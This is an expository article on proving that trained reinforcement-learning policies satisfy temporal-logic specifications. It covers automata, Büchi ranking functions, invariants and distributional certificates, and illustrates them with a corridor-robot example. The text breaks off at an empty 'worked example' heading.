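# Proving that a learned policy satisfies a temporal-logic specification with ranking-function certificates

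## Proving that a policy meets a temporal specification

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule by which an agent selects its next action. Training adjusts the policy until it collects a high reward on average, but a high average does not guarantee that the agent will always behave as required. For example, the operator of a warehouse robot may want to know that the robot will keep returning to its charging dock for as long as it runs and will never drive onto the stairs. Formal verification starts from a mathematical model of the system and a specification, which is an exact statement of the required behaviour, and tries to prove that the model satisfies the specification over infinite time.

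A certificate is a compact form of such an argument. It consists of one or more functions that assign numbers to the system's states, together with a set of states that the system never leaves. Each condition on a certificate concerns a single step, for instance that the number goes down whenever the robot moves. A person or a program can therefore check the conditions without following any run to its end, and a theorem extends the result from single steps to infinite runs.

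### The model, the policy and a robot

The usual model in this field is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over next states. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the verification tool Storm, takes both sets to be finite. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) also allows countably infinite and continuous sets, which suits a robot whose state includes its position and speed.

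An MDP leaves the choice of action open at every step. Once a trained policy is fixed, it determines how actions are chosen. Each state then has a single distribution over next states, so the MDP becomes a Markov chain, a system with random transitions but no choices. This holds however the policy is implemented. For example, *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a large language model as the policy and checks the resulting chain with Storm. The policy can also have bounded memory if the contents of the memory count as part of the state.

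The running example is a robot that moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. The dock is in cell 0 and the stairs are in cell 4, which is absorbing, meaning that the robot can never leave it. In cells 1 to 3 the robot can head for the dock or for the stairs, and the trained policy always heads for the dock. With probability 2/3 the robot then moves one cell closer, and with probability 1/3 its wheels spin and it stays put. The robot starts in cell 3, and whenever it reaches the dock, its next job takes it back there.

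### Temporal logic

A run is an infinite sequence of states, such as 3, 2, 2, 1, 0, 3 and so on. Specifications usually do not mention states directly. They mention labels, simple facts that hold in some states and not in others; here the labels are "dock" for cell 0 and "stairs" for cell 4. Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines labels with "and", "or" and "not" and with operators about time:

- G p: p holds at every step from now on.
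- F p: p holds at some step, now or later.
- p U q: q holds at some step, and p holds at every step before that.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) write three standard control tasks as LTL formulas in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*. Balancing a pole on a cart is G up, driving a car to a hilltop is F goal, and swinging a pendulum up and holding it there is FG up. FG up means that the pendulum stays up from some step onwards. The order of the operators matters because GF up would require only that the pendulum be up infinitely often, which a pendulum that swings round forever satisfies.

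The robot's specification is GF dock and G not-stairs.

### Automata and the product

An LTL formula refers to the whole future, which makes it awkward to reason about one step at a time. Verification methods therefore translate the formula into an automaton, which has finitely many states and changes state as it reads the labels of a run one by one. A Büchi automaton accepts an infinite sequence of labels if it can read the sequence in a way that visits its accepting states infinitely often. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to visit two offices infinitely often. An automaton with three states is enough for this task. It changes state as the robot reaches each office in turn, and it passes through its accepting state each time the robot completes a round of both offices. Büchi automata can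 express every LTL formula and some other properties. The properties they can express are called omega-regular.

For the corridor robot, the automaton also needs three states. It waits in q0, moves to the accepting state q1 whenever it reads "dock", and returns to q0 on the next label that is neither "dock" nor "stairs". If it ever reads "stairs", it goes to a rejecting state q2 and stays there.

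The product runs the robot and the automaton side by side. Each product state pairs a cell with an automaton state. At each step the robot moves according to the policy, and the automaton moves according to the label of the cell the robot is leaving. The product has 5 × 3 = 15 states, but from the start (3, q0) the robot can reach only five of them: (3, q0), (2, q0), (1, q0), (0, q0) and (3, q1). The pair (3, q1) occurs exactly when the robot has just left the dock. The question about labels over infinite time therefore becomes the simpler question of whether the product visits (3, q1) infinitely often. This specification is simple enough to check without the automaton, by counting visits to cell 0, but the one with the two offices, or anything more elaborate, needs the automaton's memory.

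### Automata that guess

A Büchi automaton may be nondeterministic, meaning that in some states the same label permits several moves. It accepts a sequence if at least one series of moves succeeds, but choosing that series may require knowing labels that have not occurred yet.

The formula FG a is an example of the problem. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) describes an automaton for it with a waiting state, an accepting state and a rejecting state. Each time the automaton reads an a in the waiting state, it can stay there or guess that only a's will follow and jump to the accepting state. If it reads any other label after the jump, it moves to the rejecting state and stays there.

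Now suppose that the label at each step k ≥ 2 is b with probability 1/k² and a otherwise, independently of the other steps. These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability one only finitely many b's occur and FG a holds. An automaton that jumps just before step n accepts only if no b occurs from step n on, which has probability ∏_{k≥n} (1 − 1/k²) = (n − 1)/n. This is 0.9 for n = 10 and 0.99 for n = 100. An automaton that always waits accepts with probability zero. No rule for jumping therefore makes the automaton accept with probability one, even though FG a holds with probability one.

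*Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) gives a worse case, an automaton that has to guess every next letter. It accepts every sequence of a's and b's, since for each sequence the right guesses exist. But if a fair coin produces the letters, the automaton has zero probability of guessing correctly forever, whatever strategy it uses.

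Deterministic Büchi automata, which have exactly one move from each state for each label, cannot express some specifications, such as FG a, so they are not a general remedy. Suppose that some deterministic Büchi automaton accepted exactly the sequences that satisfy FG a. After reading enough a's, it would reach an accepting state, because a sequence of only a's satisfies the formula. If it then read one b, enough further a's would bring it to an accepting state again, because a sequence with finitely many b's also satisfies the formula. Repeating this forever gives a sequence with infinitely many b's that the automaton accepts, which contradicts the assumption because that sequence violates FG a.

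Two kinds of automaton avoid this problem. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton has a first part, where it may have a choice of moves, and a deterministic second part, which contains all the accepting states and which it cannot leave. The automaton for FG a above is of this kind. *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* (Esparza, Křetínský and colleagues, 2017) traces the idea to Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, who showed that these automata express every omega-regular property. On a finite Markov chain, the product still gives the true probability if the automaton comes from one of the usual constructions. This is because the choices can depend on the state of the chain as well as the label. For FG a, the automaton can stay in its first part until the chain has entered a region where only a's occur. On an infinite chain, such as the one with probabilities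 1/k², the product may give less than the true probability. Henzinger and colleagues prove that it never gives more, so any lower bound proved for the product also holds for the policy.

Deterministic Streett automata avoid guessing but need a richer acceptance condition. The condition is a finite list of pairs (A, B) of sets of states, and for every pair, if the run visits A infinitely often, it must also visit B infinitely often. For FG a, two automaton states suffice, one for "the last label was a" and one for "the last label was something else", with a single pair in which A contains only the second state and B is empty. Since no run can visit an empty set, the run may visit A only finitely often. The robot's specification becomes two pairs, written directly over its cells. With A equal to all cells and B = {0}, the pair expresses GF dock. With A = {4} and B empty, it expresses G not-stairs,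 because cell 4 is absorbing and a robot that enters it once is there infinitely often.

The product of a Markov chain with a deterministic automaton is again a Markov chain, and the probability of acceptance in the product equals the probability of the property. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2024), in *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales*, therefore use deterministic Streett automata, because the standard martingale theory behind their proofs cannot handle the choices that nondeterministic automata introduce. Deterministic automata used to be hard to construct. Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues (2024), in *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification*, recall that about ten years earlier, the best translation in the model checker PRISM produced an automaton with 4 states for a single fairness requirement and over ten thousand states for a conjunction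 of two. For a conjunction of three, it would not finish in a week. Newer translations have largely removed this obstacle.

### Three meanings of "satisfies"

So far "the policy satisfies the specification" has sounded like a single claim. It has at least three readings, and the robot separates them.

One can require that every possible run satisfy the specification. The robot meets this requirement for G not-stairs, since no step under its policy leads to cell 4, but not for GF dock. Its wheels can spin at every step, and the resulting run 3, 3, 3, … never reaches the dock.

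But that run has probability zero, because n spins in a row have probability (1/3)ⁿ. Under a second reading, the runs are random and the specification must hold almost surely, meaning with probability one. The robot meets this requirement. A weaker version requires only a probability of at least p. Henzinger and colleagues use a random walk on the number line that starts between 2 and 3 and at each step adds a number drawn uniformly from −2 to 1, but freezes permanently if it goes above 100. The walk drifts to the left, so it is very likely to be at or below zero infinitely often, but this is not certain because a long streak of steps to the right can carry it past 100.

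The third reading concerns the probability distribution over states instead of any individual run. The robot starts in cell 3. At step 1 it is in cell 3 with probability 1/3 and in cell 2 with probability 2/3, and at step 3 it is at the dock with probability 8/27, or about 0.30. The starting cell and the policy completely determine this sequence of distributions. Akshay, Neysari and Žikelić (2025), in *Omega-regular Verification and Control for Distributional Specifications in MDPs*, apply temporal formulas to such sequences, for example that the probability of one particular state is at least 0.249 infinitely often. This reading suits large populations, such as a fleet of identical robots or the molecules in a reaction, where the distribution describes what fraction of the population is in each state.

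This reading can give different answers from the one for random runs. The probability that the robot is at the dock converges to 2/11, about 0.18. So "infinitely often, the probability of being at the dock is at least 0.2" is false, even though the robot almost surely returns to the dock infinitely often.

### Why testing does not settle the matter

A finite test of the robot can refute G not-stairs, since one fall down the stairs violates the formula, but it cannot prove that the robot satisfies it. For GF dock, a finite test can do neither, because every finite piece of a run, however many dock visits it contains, can continue in some ways that satisfy the formula and in others that violate it.

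Statistics over many finite runs do not establish what happens over infinite time, because an event too rare to appear in a test can decide the outcome. Suppose that on each step from cell 3 the robot had a one-in-a-million chance of slipping onto the stairs. It spends about 3/11 of its time in cell 3, so the probability of seeing a slip in a test of 10,000 steps would be roughly 0.3%. Over infinite time the robot would slip with probability 1, so the probability that it satisfies the specification would be 0 instead of 1.

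In *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015) show that if one knows the chain is finite and every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01, about 500 visits to each of two states without leaving the pair give 99% confidence that the chain can never leave it. But observation alone cannot establish that lower bound. Yang and colleagues prove a related limit for learning, using two environments that differ only in which of two actions leads to the goal. Every informative transition has probability p, so the learner sees one within N steps with probability at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For any N, a small enough p makes this probability arbitrarily small. A proof by certificate avoids this limit because it starts from a model with given transition probabilities, but it does not establish that the model is correct.

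### Finite models

If the model is known and finite, probabilistic model checking solves the problem completely without certificates. It computes the probability that a policy satisfies an LTL formula, and *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces it back to algorithms of the 1980s. The standard algorithm, as summarised by Andriushchenko and colleagues, builds the product, finds the accepting end components, and computes the probability of reaching one of them. An end component is a set of product states, with some of their actions, in which the system can remain forever and still get from any state in the set to any other. It is accepting if remaining there and visiting everything in it satisfies the acceptance condition.

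With a fixed policy and a deterministic automaton, no choices remain, and the end components that matter are the bottom components, which are groups of states that can all reach one another and that no transition leaves. A run of a finite Markov chain almost surely enters a bottom component and then visits every state in it infinitely often. The probability of reaching an accepting bottom component follows from a system of linear equations. It is 1 for states inside an accepting component and 0 for states that cannot reach one. For every other state, it is the average of the successors' probabilities, weighted by the transition probabilities.

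In the robot's product, the five reachable states form one bottom component, which contains the accepting state (3, q1). The robot starts inside this component, so it satisfies the specification with probability 1. The value 2/3 doesn't affect this result, because whether a property holds almost surely on a finite chain depends only on which transitions are possible. A robot whose wheels gripped one time in a hundred would also satisfy the specification with probability 1.

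The method can handle large models. In their tutorial, Volk and colleagues build a model of a children's board game with around 22,500 states, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues cite a study of the Bluetooth protocol whose models had more than 10¹⁰ states. But the tool has to explore the states, and if the model contains an unbounded counter, the exploration may never end.

### Infinite models, invariants and ranking functions

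On an infinite chain, knowing which transitions are possible is no longer enough to tell whether GF dock holds with probability one. Suppose the corridor has no stairs and its cells are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on without end. The job at the dock takes the robot to cell 1, and from every other cell the robot moves towards the dock with probability p and away from it with probability 1 − p. The same transitions are possible for p = 1/2 and p = 0.4. For p = 1/2, this is essentially the fair random walk, which Kura and Unno (2025), in *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification*, use as an example of a system that returns to its starting point infinitely often with probability one. For p = 0.4, the robot in cell 1 reaches the dock with probability only 2/3. Each time it leaves the dock, it therefore has a 1/3 chance of never returning, so the probability of GF dock is zero.

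Continuous states raise the same difficulty, and they are the normal case for a neural network that receives positions and velocities. One response is to divide the state space into a grid and apply a finite method to the cells. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy describe this approach and its alternative, certificates, which work on the original space. Grids can become very large, since six dimensions with 100 intervals each already make 10¹² cells. A certificate can be a short formula no matter how many states it covers.

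The proof combines two older tools from the verification of ordinary programs. A countdown loop shows what each does: "while m ≠ 0, replace m by m − 1", where m is an integer that starts at 10.

An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains the starting state and that no step leaves. For the countdown, the set of all m ≥ 0 is an inductive invariant. It contains 10, and if m ≥ 0 and the loop is still running, then m ≥ 1, so m − 1 ≥ 0. Therefore m never becomes negative. An invariant proves that something bad never happens. For the robot, the set of cells 0 to 3 proves that it never reaches the stairs, because the set contains the starting cell 3, no step leaves it, and the stairs lie outside it. An invariant cannot prove that a task is ever completed, since a loop that left m at 10 forever would have the same invariant.

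A ranking function proves progress by assigning each state a non-negative number that falls by at least 1 at every step until the system reaches its target. If the number starts at 10, it can fall at most 10 times, so the system reaches its target within 10 steps. For the countdown, m itself is a ranking function, but only because the invariant rules out states where m is negative. If the loop started at m = −1, it would run for ever, with m falling by 1 each time.

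*Certified Policy Verification and Synthesis for MDPs under Distributional Reach-avoidance Properties* (2024) combines an invariant and a ranking function in one certificate for specifications about distributions over states. The invariant contains every distribution that the policy can produce and lies inside the safe set. The ranking function decreases by at least 1 per step until the distribution reaches the target.

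A recurring goal needs more than an ordinary ranking function, as a program by Kura and Unno shows. The program sets m to n, counts m down to 0, increases n by 1 and repeats these steps forever. Within each countdown, m is a ranking function, so every countdown ends and the program restarts infinitely often. But m is not a ranking function for the whole program, because it goes back up at every restart. No fixed number of steps bounds all the countdowns, because n keeps growing.

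The robot's distance from the dock behaves similarly. It falls from 3 to 0, then jumps back to 3 when the next job arrives, so a certificate for GF dock must allow an increase at the dock and nowhere else. Büchi ranking functions are based on this idea. The distance also fails to fall when the wheels spin. No ranking function can prove the specification for every run, because a run in which the wheels spin forever violates it. But the distance drops by an average of 2/3 per step in cells 1 to 3, and Streett supermartingales require only a decrease in expectation, so they can prove that the specification holds with probability one.

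## Büchi ranking functions with inductive invariants

Suppose for now that the robot's wheels never spin, so every move succeeds. Its distance from the dock then falls by 1 at every step except the one that leaves the dock. A Büchi ranking function generalises this distance and can prove that a system visits its accepting states infinitely often. A state may have several possible successors, but the proof does not depend on their probabilities.

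### The rule

Chatterjee, Goharshady and colleagues (2024), in *Sound and Complete Witnesses for Template-based Verification of LTL Properties*, give the rule for computer programs. It applies to any system in which every state has at least one successor and some states count as accepting. A certificate is a pair (C, I), where C assigns a real number to each state and I is a set of states. It has to meet three conditions:

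- Every initial state lies in I and has C ≥ 0.
- Every step from a state in I with C ≥ 0 leads to a state that also lies in I and has C ≥ 0.
- If such a step starts from a non-accepting state, C falls by at least 1.

C may increase by any amount on a step from an accepting state. Chatterjee and colleagues define only C and assume that an invariant comes with the program. Akshay and colleagues include the invariant in the certificate, which is the form used here.

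For the robot, the accepting state is the dock, state 0. The ranking function is C(n) = n, and I is the invariant {0, 1, 2, 3} that ruled out the stairs. The steps from 3 to 2, 2 to 1 and 1 to 0 each lower C by 1. The step from 0 to 3 raises C, which the rule permits because the step starts at the dock. The certificate therefore proves both parts of the robot's specification.

Without the invariant, the check would fail at cell 4, where the robot would stay forever with C = 4. Setting C(4) = −1 would also fix this, since the conditions apply only where C ≥ 0. The states in I with C ≥ 0 always form an inductive invariant, so C could encode the invariant as well as the ranking. A separate I often allows a simpler formula for C, as it does here.

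The same certificate works on the product with the specification's automaton, after a small shift. The accepting state is now (3, q1), which the product enters one step after the robot is at the dock. C is 4 on (3, q0), 3 on (2, q0), 2 on (1, q0), 1 on (0, q0) and 0 on (3, q1). The step from (3, q1) to (2, q0) raises C from 0 to 3.

The required decrease of 1 is a convention. *Vector Certificates for ω-regular Specifications* (Oumer, Murali and Zamani, 2026) allows any fixed positive amount η, and dividing C by η turns it into 1. The amount must be fixed because C could otherwise fall forever by smaller and smaller steps, like the distance to the dock for a robot that halves it at every step and never arrives.

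### Soundness

Every state in a run s₀, s₁, s₂, … of a system with a certificate (C, I) lies in I and satisfies C ≥ 0. This holds for s₀ by the first condition, and if it holds for one state, it holds for the next by the second condition.

Let sᵢ be any state on the run, and let c = C(sᵢ). Suppose the k states sᵢ, …, sᵢ₊ₖ₋₁ are all non-accepting. Each step from one of these states lowers C by at least 1, so C(sᵢ₊ₖ) ≤ c − k. But C(sᵢ₊ₖ) ≥ 0, so k ≤ c. The run thus reaches an accepting state at most c steps after sᵢ.

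The step out of that accepting state leads to a state with a new value c′, which may be much larger than c but is still finite. By the same argument, the run reaches another accepting state within c′ steps. Repeating this argument shows that the run visits accepting states infinitely often.

The value of C thus bounds the number of steps until the next visit to an accepting state, but no single bound need cover all visits. In Kura and Unno's program of ever longer countdowns, C = m is a valid certificate if the states with m = 0 are accepting, because C may increase by any amount there.

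### Completeness and finite branching

Conversely, if every run visits accepting states infinitely often and each state has only one successor, then a certificate exists. Let I be the set of reachable states and let C(s) be the number of steps from s to the next accepting state, with C(s) = 0 if s is accepting. C(s) is finite on I because the run from s reaches an accepting state, and it falls by 1 at each step until then.

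If states can have several successors, runs from s may take different numbers of steps to reach an accepting state. Let C(s) then be the largest such number over all runs from s. For a non-accepting s, C(s) is 1 plus the largest value of C among its successors, so C falls by at least 1 whichever successor comes next. It only remains to prove that C(s) is finite.

Suppose that C(s) is infinite for some reachable state s. Then s is non-accepting. If every state has finitely many successors, at least one successor of s must also have an infinite value, because the largest of finitely many finite numbers is finite. The same reasoning applies to that successor, and repeating it gives a run that never again reaches an accepting state, which contradicts the assumption. This is the argument behind König's lemma, by which an infinite tree whose nodes each have finitely many children contains an infinite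 path. In the programs that Chatterjee and colleagues study, every state has finitely many successors, because each program has finitely many transitions and each transition leads from a given state to a single next state.

The result can fail when a state has infinitely many successors. For example, in an endless corridor, the robot could leave the dock and stop at a counter to collect an order that can send it to any cell n ≥ 1. From there it drives back to the dock one cell per step, so every run returns to the dock infinitely often. But C must be at least n in cell n, because it has to fall n times without becoming negative. At the counter, C must therefore be at least n + 1 for every n, which is impossible for a real number. This problem would not arise if the robot received the order at the dock, because C may rise by any amount there.

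The usual remedy is to let C take ordinals as values. The ordinals extend the natural numbers, and the first one after them, ω, is larger than every natural number. No sequence of ordinals can decrease forever, so the soundness argument still works. In the example, setting C = ω at the counter is enough, since every ordinal below ω is a natural number. The certificate then gives a deadline only once the order is known, not at the counter. Apt and Plotkin (1981), in *A Cook's Tour of Countable Nondeterminism*, found that termination proofs for programs with such infinite choices need ordinals. Urban and Miné, in *An Abstract Domain to Infer Ordinal-Valued Ranking Functions*, compute ordinal ranks automatically, as polynomials in ω whose coefficients depend on the program's variables.

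### Some run or every run

Chatterjee and colleagues also give a weaker version of the rule, which proves that at least one run visits accepting states infinitely often. C has to be non-negative at one initial state instead of all, and the step conditions have to hold for at least one successor of each state instead of every one. The soundness argument is the same as before, applied to a run that always moves to a suitable successor.

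The two versions give different results for the original robot, whose wheels can spin. From cell 3 it can move to cell 2, which lowers C(n) = n by 1, or stay in cell 3, which leaves C unchanged. The some-run conditions hold, so the robot can return to the dock infinitely often. No all-runs certificate exists, because the wheels may spin forever. Even a robot that might slip onto the stairs would satisfy the some-run conditions.

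This is a weak guarantee about a policy, but it is what one needs to prove that a policy violates a specification. A run violates GF dock exactly when it satisfies FG not-dock. The guessing automaton for FG a recognises such runs if a is replaced by "not-dock". For the robot with spinning wheels, one some-run certificate has C = 1 on cell 3 with the automaton waiting, C = 0 on cell 3 with the automaton in its accepting state, and C = −1 everywhere else. It describes the run in which the wheels spin forever.

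The some-run version is complete even with infinitely many successors. Let I be the set of states from which some run visits accepting states infinitely often. For s in I, let C(s) be the smallest number of steps to an accepting state in I, and let C be −1 outside I. From every non-accepting state in I, C decreases by exactly 1 at the next state on a shortest path. Every accepting state in I has at least one successor in I. Chatterjee and colleagues instead start from a single accepting run. If the run goes round a cycle containing an accepting state, they repeat that cycle forever; otherwise they remove the cycles, so that no state has two different distances.

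Choosing a successor on a shortest path matters because a proof that picks any successor from which acceptance is still possible may never reach acceptance. In the automaton for FG a, for example, staying in the waiting state always leaves an accepting run available, so such a proof could choose that state forever. The completeness proof by Akshay and colleagues has this gap because it picks the first suitable automaton state in a fixed order. Choosing the successor by distance closes the gap, so their theorem still holds.

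### Why the all-runs version needs a deterministic automaton

When the accepting states come from a nondeterministic automaton, the all-runs version requires every run of the automaton to accept. A system whose label is a at every step satisfies FG a, but the product has a run in which the automaton waits forever and never accepts, so no all-runs certificate exists for this product. If the system is also nondeterministic, the some-run version proves too little, because it only shows that one of the system's behaviours satisfies the specification. A correct proof must show that for every run of the system, some run of the automaton accepts.

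A deterministic automaton removes the difficulty, because each run of the system then corresponds to exactly one run of the automaton. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the all-runs version is sound and complete for every specification that has a deterministic Büchi automaton, given finite branching.

A nondeterministic automaton does not extend this class if it accepts a sequence only when all of its runs on that sequence visit accepting states infinitely often. Such an automaton rejects a sequence if some run visits accepting states only finitely often. Kupferman explains in *Automata Theory and Model Checking* that nondeterminism adds no expressive power under this "finitely often" condition, so some deterministic automaton recognises the rejected sequences. The same deterministic automaton, with the ordinary Büchi condition, recognises the accepted ones.

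According to Kupferman, a specification has a deterministic Büchi automaton exactly when there is a regular set of finite sequences such that a run satisfies the specification if and only if infinitely many of its prefixes belong to the set. For GF dock, the set contains the finite sequences that end at the dock. For "every request eventually gets an answer", it contains those that leave no request open. FG up, the specification for the pendulum, has no such set. When a specification has no deterministic Büchi automaton, it sometimes helps to prove a stronger one that does. For example, the system whose label is always a satisfies G a, which implies FG a and has a deterministic automaton.

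None of this is necessary if the system is deterministic. The system then has only one run from each initial state, so the only choices in the product are the automaton's, and one successful sequence of choices is enough. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that the some-run version then works with any Büchi automaton. If there are several initial states, C must be non-negative at all of them. Akshay and colleagues use this form for sequences of distributions.

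### Ranking violations instead

To show that every run of a system with several possible behaviours satisfies a specification such as FG up, one can show that no run violates it. A nondeterministic Büchi automaton can recognise the violations of any omega-regular specification, and the dual rule can then prove that no violation exists. Failing to find a some-run certificate for a violation does not prove this, since the search may have missed one.

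In *Neural Model Checking*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues use this rule to verify hardware designs. They form the product of the system with the automaton for violations and look for a function V that never increases at any step and strictly decreases at every step from an accepting state. V takes values in an order that permits no infinite descent, so a run can visit accepting states only finitely often, and the automaton accepts no run of the system. The automaton can be nondeterministic here, because ruling out violations means showing that no sequence of its choices accepts any run.

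For the robot whose moves always succeed, we again use the automaton for FG not-dock. On the invariant {0, 1, 2, 3}, let V be 3 while the automaton is waiting, n + 1 when it is accepting and the robot is in cell n, and 0 when it is rejecting. After a guess, the robot is in cell 2 or closer to the dock, so V is at most 3. V then falls by 1 at each step until the robot reaches the dock, and by 1 more when the automaton rejects. V doesn't have to rise when the robot leaves the dock, because the guess has failed by then. The invariant is still necessary, since a robot on the stairs would violate GF dock. Giacobbe and colleagues use no separate invariant and require the two conditions in all states, reachable or not.

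Oumer and colleagues derive the same conditions, starting instead from a Büchi ranking function. They change its inequalities so that the function decreases on a set of states that the system should visit only finitely often and does not increase elsewhere.

On a finite system the dual rule is complete with natural numbers, because V can be the largest number of accepting states that a run may still visit, counting the present one. On an infinite system, natural numbers may not suffice, even with finite branching. Suppose that a robot charges at the dock for any number of steps, possibly forever, gaining one unit per step. If it stops charging, it roams for one step per unit and then parks at the dock for good. Every run satisfies FG dock, including the one in which the robot charges forever. Each charging state has only two successors, but the number of steps that the robot may still spend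 away from the dock has no upper limit, so V would have to exceed every natural number there. König's lemma does not give a bound, because the infinite run that it produces is the one that charges forever, which satisfies FG dock.

The rule is complete in general if ranks can be ordinals. Vardi (1996) states this as an "if and only if" theorem in *Rank Predicates vs. Progress Measures in Concurrent-Program Verification* and credits it to his papers of 1987 to 1991.

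### Origins in program verification

The dual rule grew out of work on fair termination. In a simple example, two processes share a number x and a flag. One adds 1 to x for as long as the flag is up, and the other lowers the flag, which ends the program. If the scheduler is allowed to never run the second process, the program may never end. A fair scheduler eventually runs every process, so the program always terminates, although there is no bound on how long it takes.

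Apt, Pnueli and Stavi (1984), in *Fair Termination Revisited*, prove termination of this kind by adding variables that count down to an action's turn, then ranking the extended states. Alur and Henzinger, in *Finitary Fairness*, describe the standard complete method, in which a rank never rises and must eventually fall. They note that natural numbers are not always enough for these ranks, for the same reason as with the charging robot.

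Vardi (1987) made the link to temporal logic in *Verification of Concurrent Programs*. He proposed writing a second program that reads the computation of the first and runs forever only if that computation is incorrect. The first program is correct exactly if the two together terminate. If a Büchi automaton recognises the incorrect computations, "running forever" becomes "visiting accepting states infinitely often", and a proof of fair termination becomes a proof of a temporal specification. Vardi's 1996 paper also shows that the ranks used in such proofs are interchangeable with Klarlund's progress measures, which label each program state with how close it is to satisfying a property. *Termination Analysis by Learning Terminating Programs* used the idea again in 2014, with a rank that falls whenever a program visits its final location.

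The rule that ranks progress towards accepting states comes more directly from ordinary ranking functions. Urban and Miné (2015) had already adapted ranking functions to temporal properties of programs, and computed starting conditions under which the properties hold, in *Inference of ranking functions for proving temporal properties by abstract interpretation*. Chatterjee and colleagues added versions that are complete and suit an automatic search for formulas.

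### Using the rule on a learned policy

The proofs above use only the program's steps, not its form, so they also apply to a trained policy acting in an environment, even if the policy is a large neural network. To apply them, we have to define what counts as a possible step.

If the policy always selects the same action in the same state and the environment responds deterministically, each state has one successor. This is the most favourable case because the proof can use any Büchi automaton for the specification. A policy that samples its actions can often be made deterministic after training by always taking its most probable action, but the result is a different policy and needs its own proof.

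One can treat noise as an adversary that picks the worst possible outcome at every step. Oumer and colleagues model systems this way by giving each state a set of possible next states, and the all-runs conditions must hold for every state in that set. For example, a policy might move a vehicle half a metre towards its dock at each step, while an uneven floor shifts it by up to 0.3 metres either way. Every position within 0.8 metres counts as being at the dock, and each new job places the vehicle at most 3 metres away. Outside the dock area, the distance x falls by at least 0.2 metres per step and stays positive. So C(x) = 5x is a certificate on the invariant 0 ≤ x ≤ 3, and the vehicle returns within 15 steps of starting any job. The completeness proof does not cover this system, because each position has infinitely many possible successors, but soundness does not depend on that proof.

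A proof of this kind holds for any probabilities of the disturbances, as long as the disturbances stay within the stated limits. This is useful when the probabilities are uncertain, but the limits have to be tight enough to guarantee progress. The corridor robot has no such certificate, but it would have one if its wheels could spin at most twice in a row. Let k be the number of spins since the last successful move and include k in the state. Then C(n, k) = 3n − k falls by 1 at every spin and by at least 1 at every successful move, so the robot reaches the dock within 9 steps. But the robot's model has no such limit, and normally distributed noise can likewise be of any size. An adversary that can choose such outcomes at every step will usually defeat the policy, even when the policy succeeds with probability one.

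## Specifications on how probability mass moves

The corridor robot has no all-runs certificate for GF dock, because its wheels may spin forever. But it has only one sequence of distributions, so the ranking rule applies to that sequence directly. Akshay and colleagues base their certificates on this fact.

### A system without chance

Let μ be a distribution over states, with μ(s) the mass at state s. Let M(μ) be the distribution after one step under a fixed policy. Its mass at s is the sum, over all states r, of μ(r) times the probability of moving from r to s.

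*MDPs as Distribution Transformers* (Akshay, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2023) applies the same view to an MDP whose policy has not been fixed. The current distribution and the action probabilities chosen in each state determine the next distribution, so an MDP viewed this way has choices but no randomness. Once the policy is fixed, each initial distribution leads to a single sequence of distributions.

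A distributional specification uses inequalities about masses as its labels, such as "the mass at the dock is at least 0.2" or "the mass in cell 1 is at least the mass in cell 2". Each distribution is labelled with the inequalities it satisfies, so the sequence μ₀, μ₁, μ₂, … produces an infinite sequence of labels. The policy satisfies the specification if a Büchi automaton, which may be nondeterministic, accepts that sequence of labels.

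### Policies that depend on the distribution

An ordinary policy's action probabilities depend only on the current state. Akshay and colleagues also allow what they call distributionally memoryless policies, whose action probabilities can depend on the current distribution over states as well, but not on how that distribution arose.

An MDP with three states shows why the extra freedom can matter. In state A the agent can stay or move to B, from B it always moves to C, and from C it stays or moves to A with probability 1/2 each. Suppose that 3/4 of the mass starts in A and 1/4 in B, and that the mass at B must be exactly 1/4 at every step. All the mass at B leaves at each step, so 1/4 must arrive from A. The mass at A shrinks from 3/4 to 1/2, 3/8, 5/16 and so on, so the fraction that moves to B must be 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 4/5 and so on. Akshay, Chatterjee and colleagues use this example to show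 that a policy may need infinite memory as well as randomisation. A policy that takes the distribution as input needs only one formula, which is to move from A to B with probability 1/(4a), where a is the current mass at A.

Distributionally memoryless policies are sufficient for reaching a set of distributions or staying inside one, but not for every omega-regular specification. Suppose that all the mass starts in X, can move to Y or Z, and then returns to X. The specification requires all the mass to be in Y infinitely often and all of it to be in Z infinitely often. A policy with one bit of memory can satisfy this by alternating between Y and Z. A distributionally memoryless policy cannot, because the distribution is the same whenever the mass is back in X, so the policy must split the mass the same way every time. This limitation affects policy search more than verification, because a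 trained policy's bounded memory can be included in the state.

### The certificate

The product now consists of pairs (q, μ) of an automaton state and a distribution. At each step the automaton reads the labels of μ and makes a permitted move to some q′, while the distribution becomes M(μ). A certificate is a function C on these pairs together with a set I of pairs. It must meet the some-run conditions for Büchi ranking functions, except that every initial pair (q₀, μ₀) must lie in I and have C ≥ 0. From each pair (q, μ) in I with C ≥ 0, there must be at least one permitted move to some q′ such that (q′, M(μ)) lies in I and has C ≥ 0. If q is not accepting, C must also fall by at least 1 on that move. The earlier soundness proof still applies. The conditions involve no expectation, because each distribution μ has only one successor, M(μ).

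Akshay and colleagues prove that the rule is complete for every omega-regular specification, whereas the all-runs rule is complete only for those with a deterministic Büchi automaton. The stronger result comes from the system, not from a change in the inequalities. Only the automaton is nondeterministic, and the whole sequence of labels is fixed in advance, so an accepting run exists whenever the specification holds.

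### A worked example

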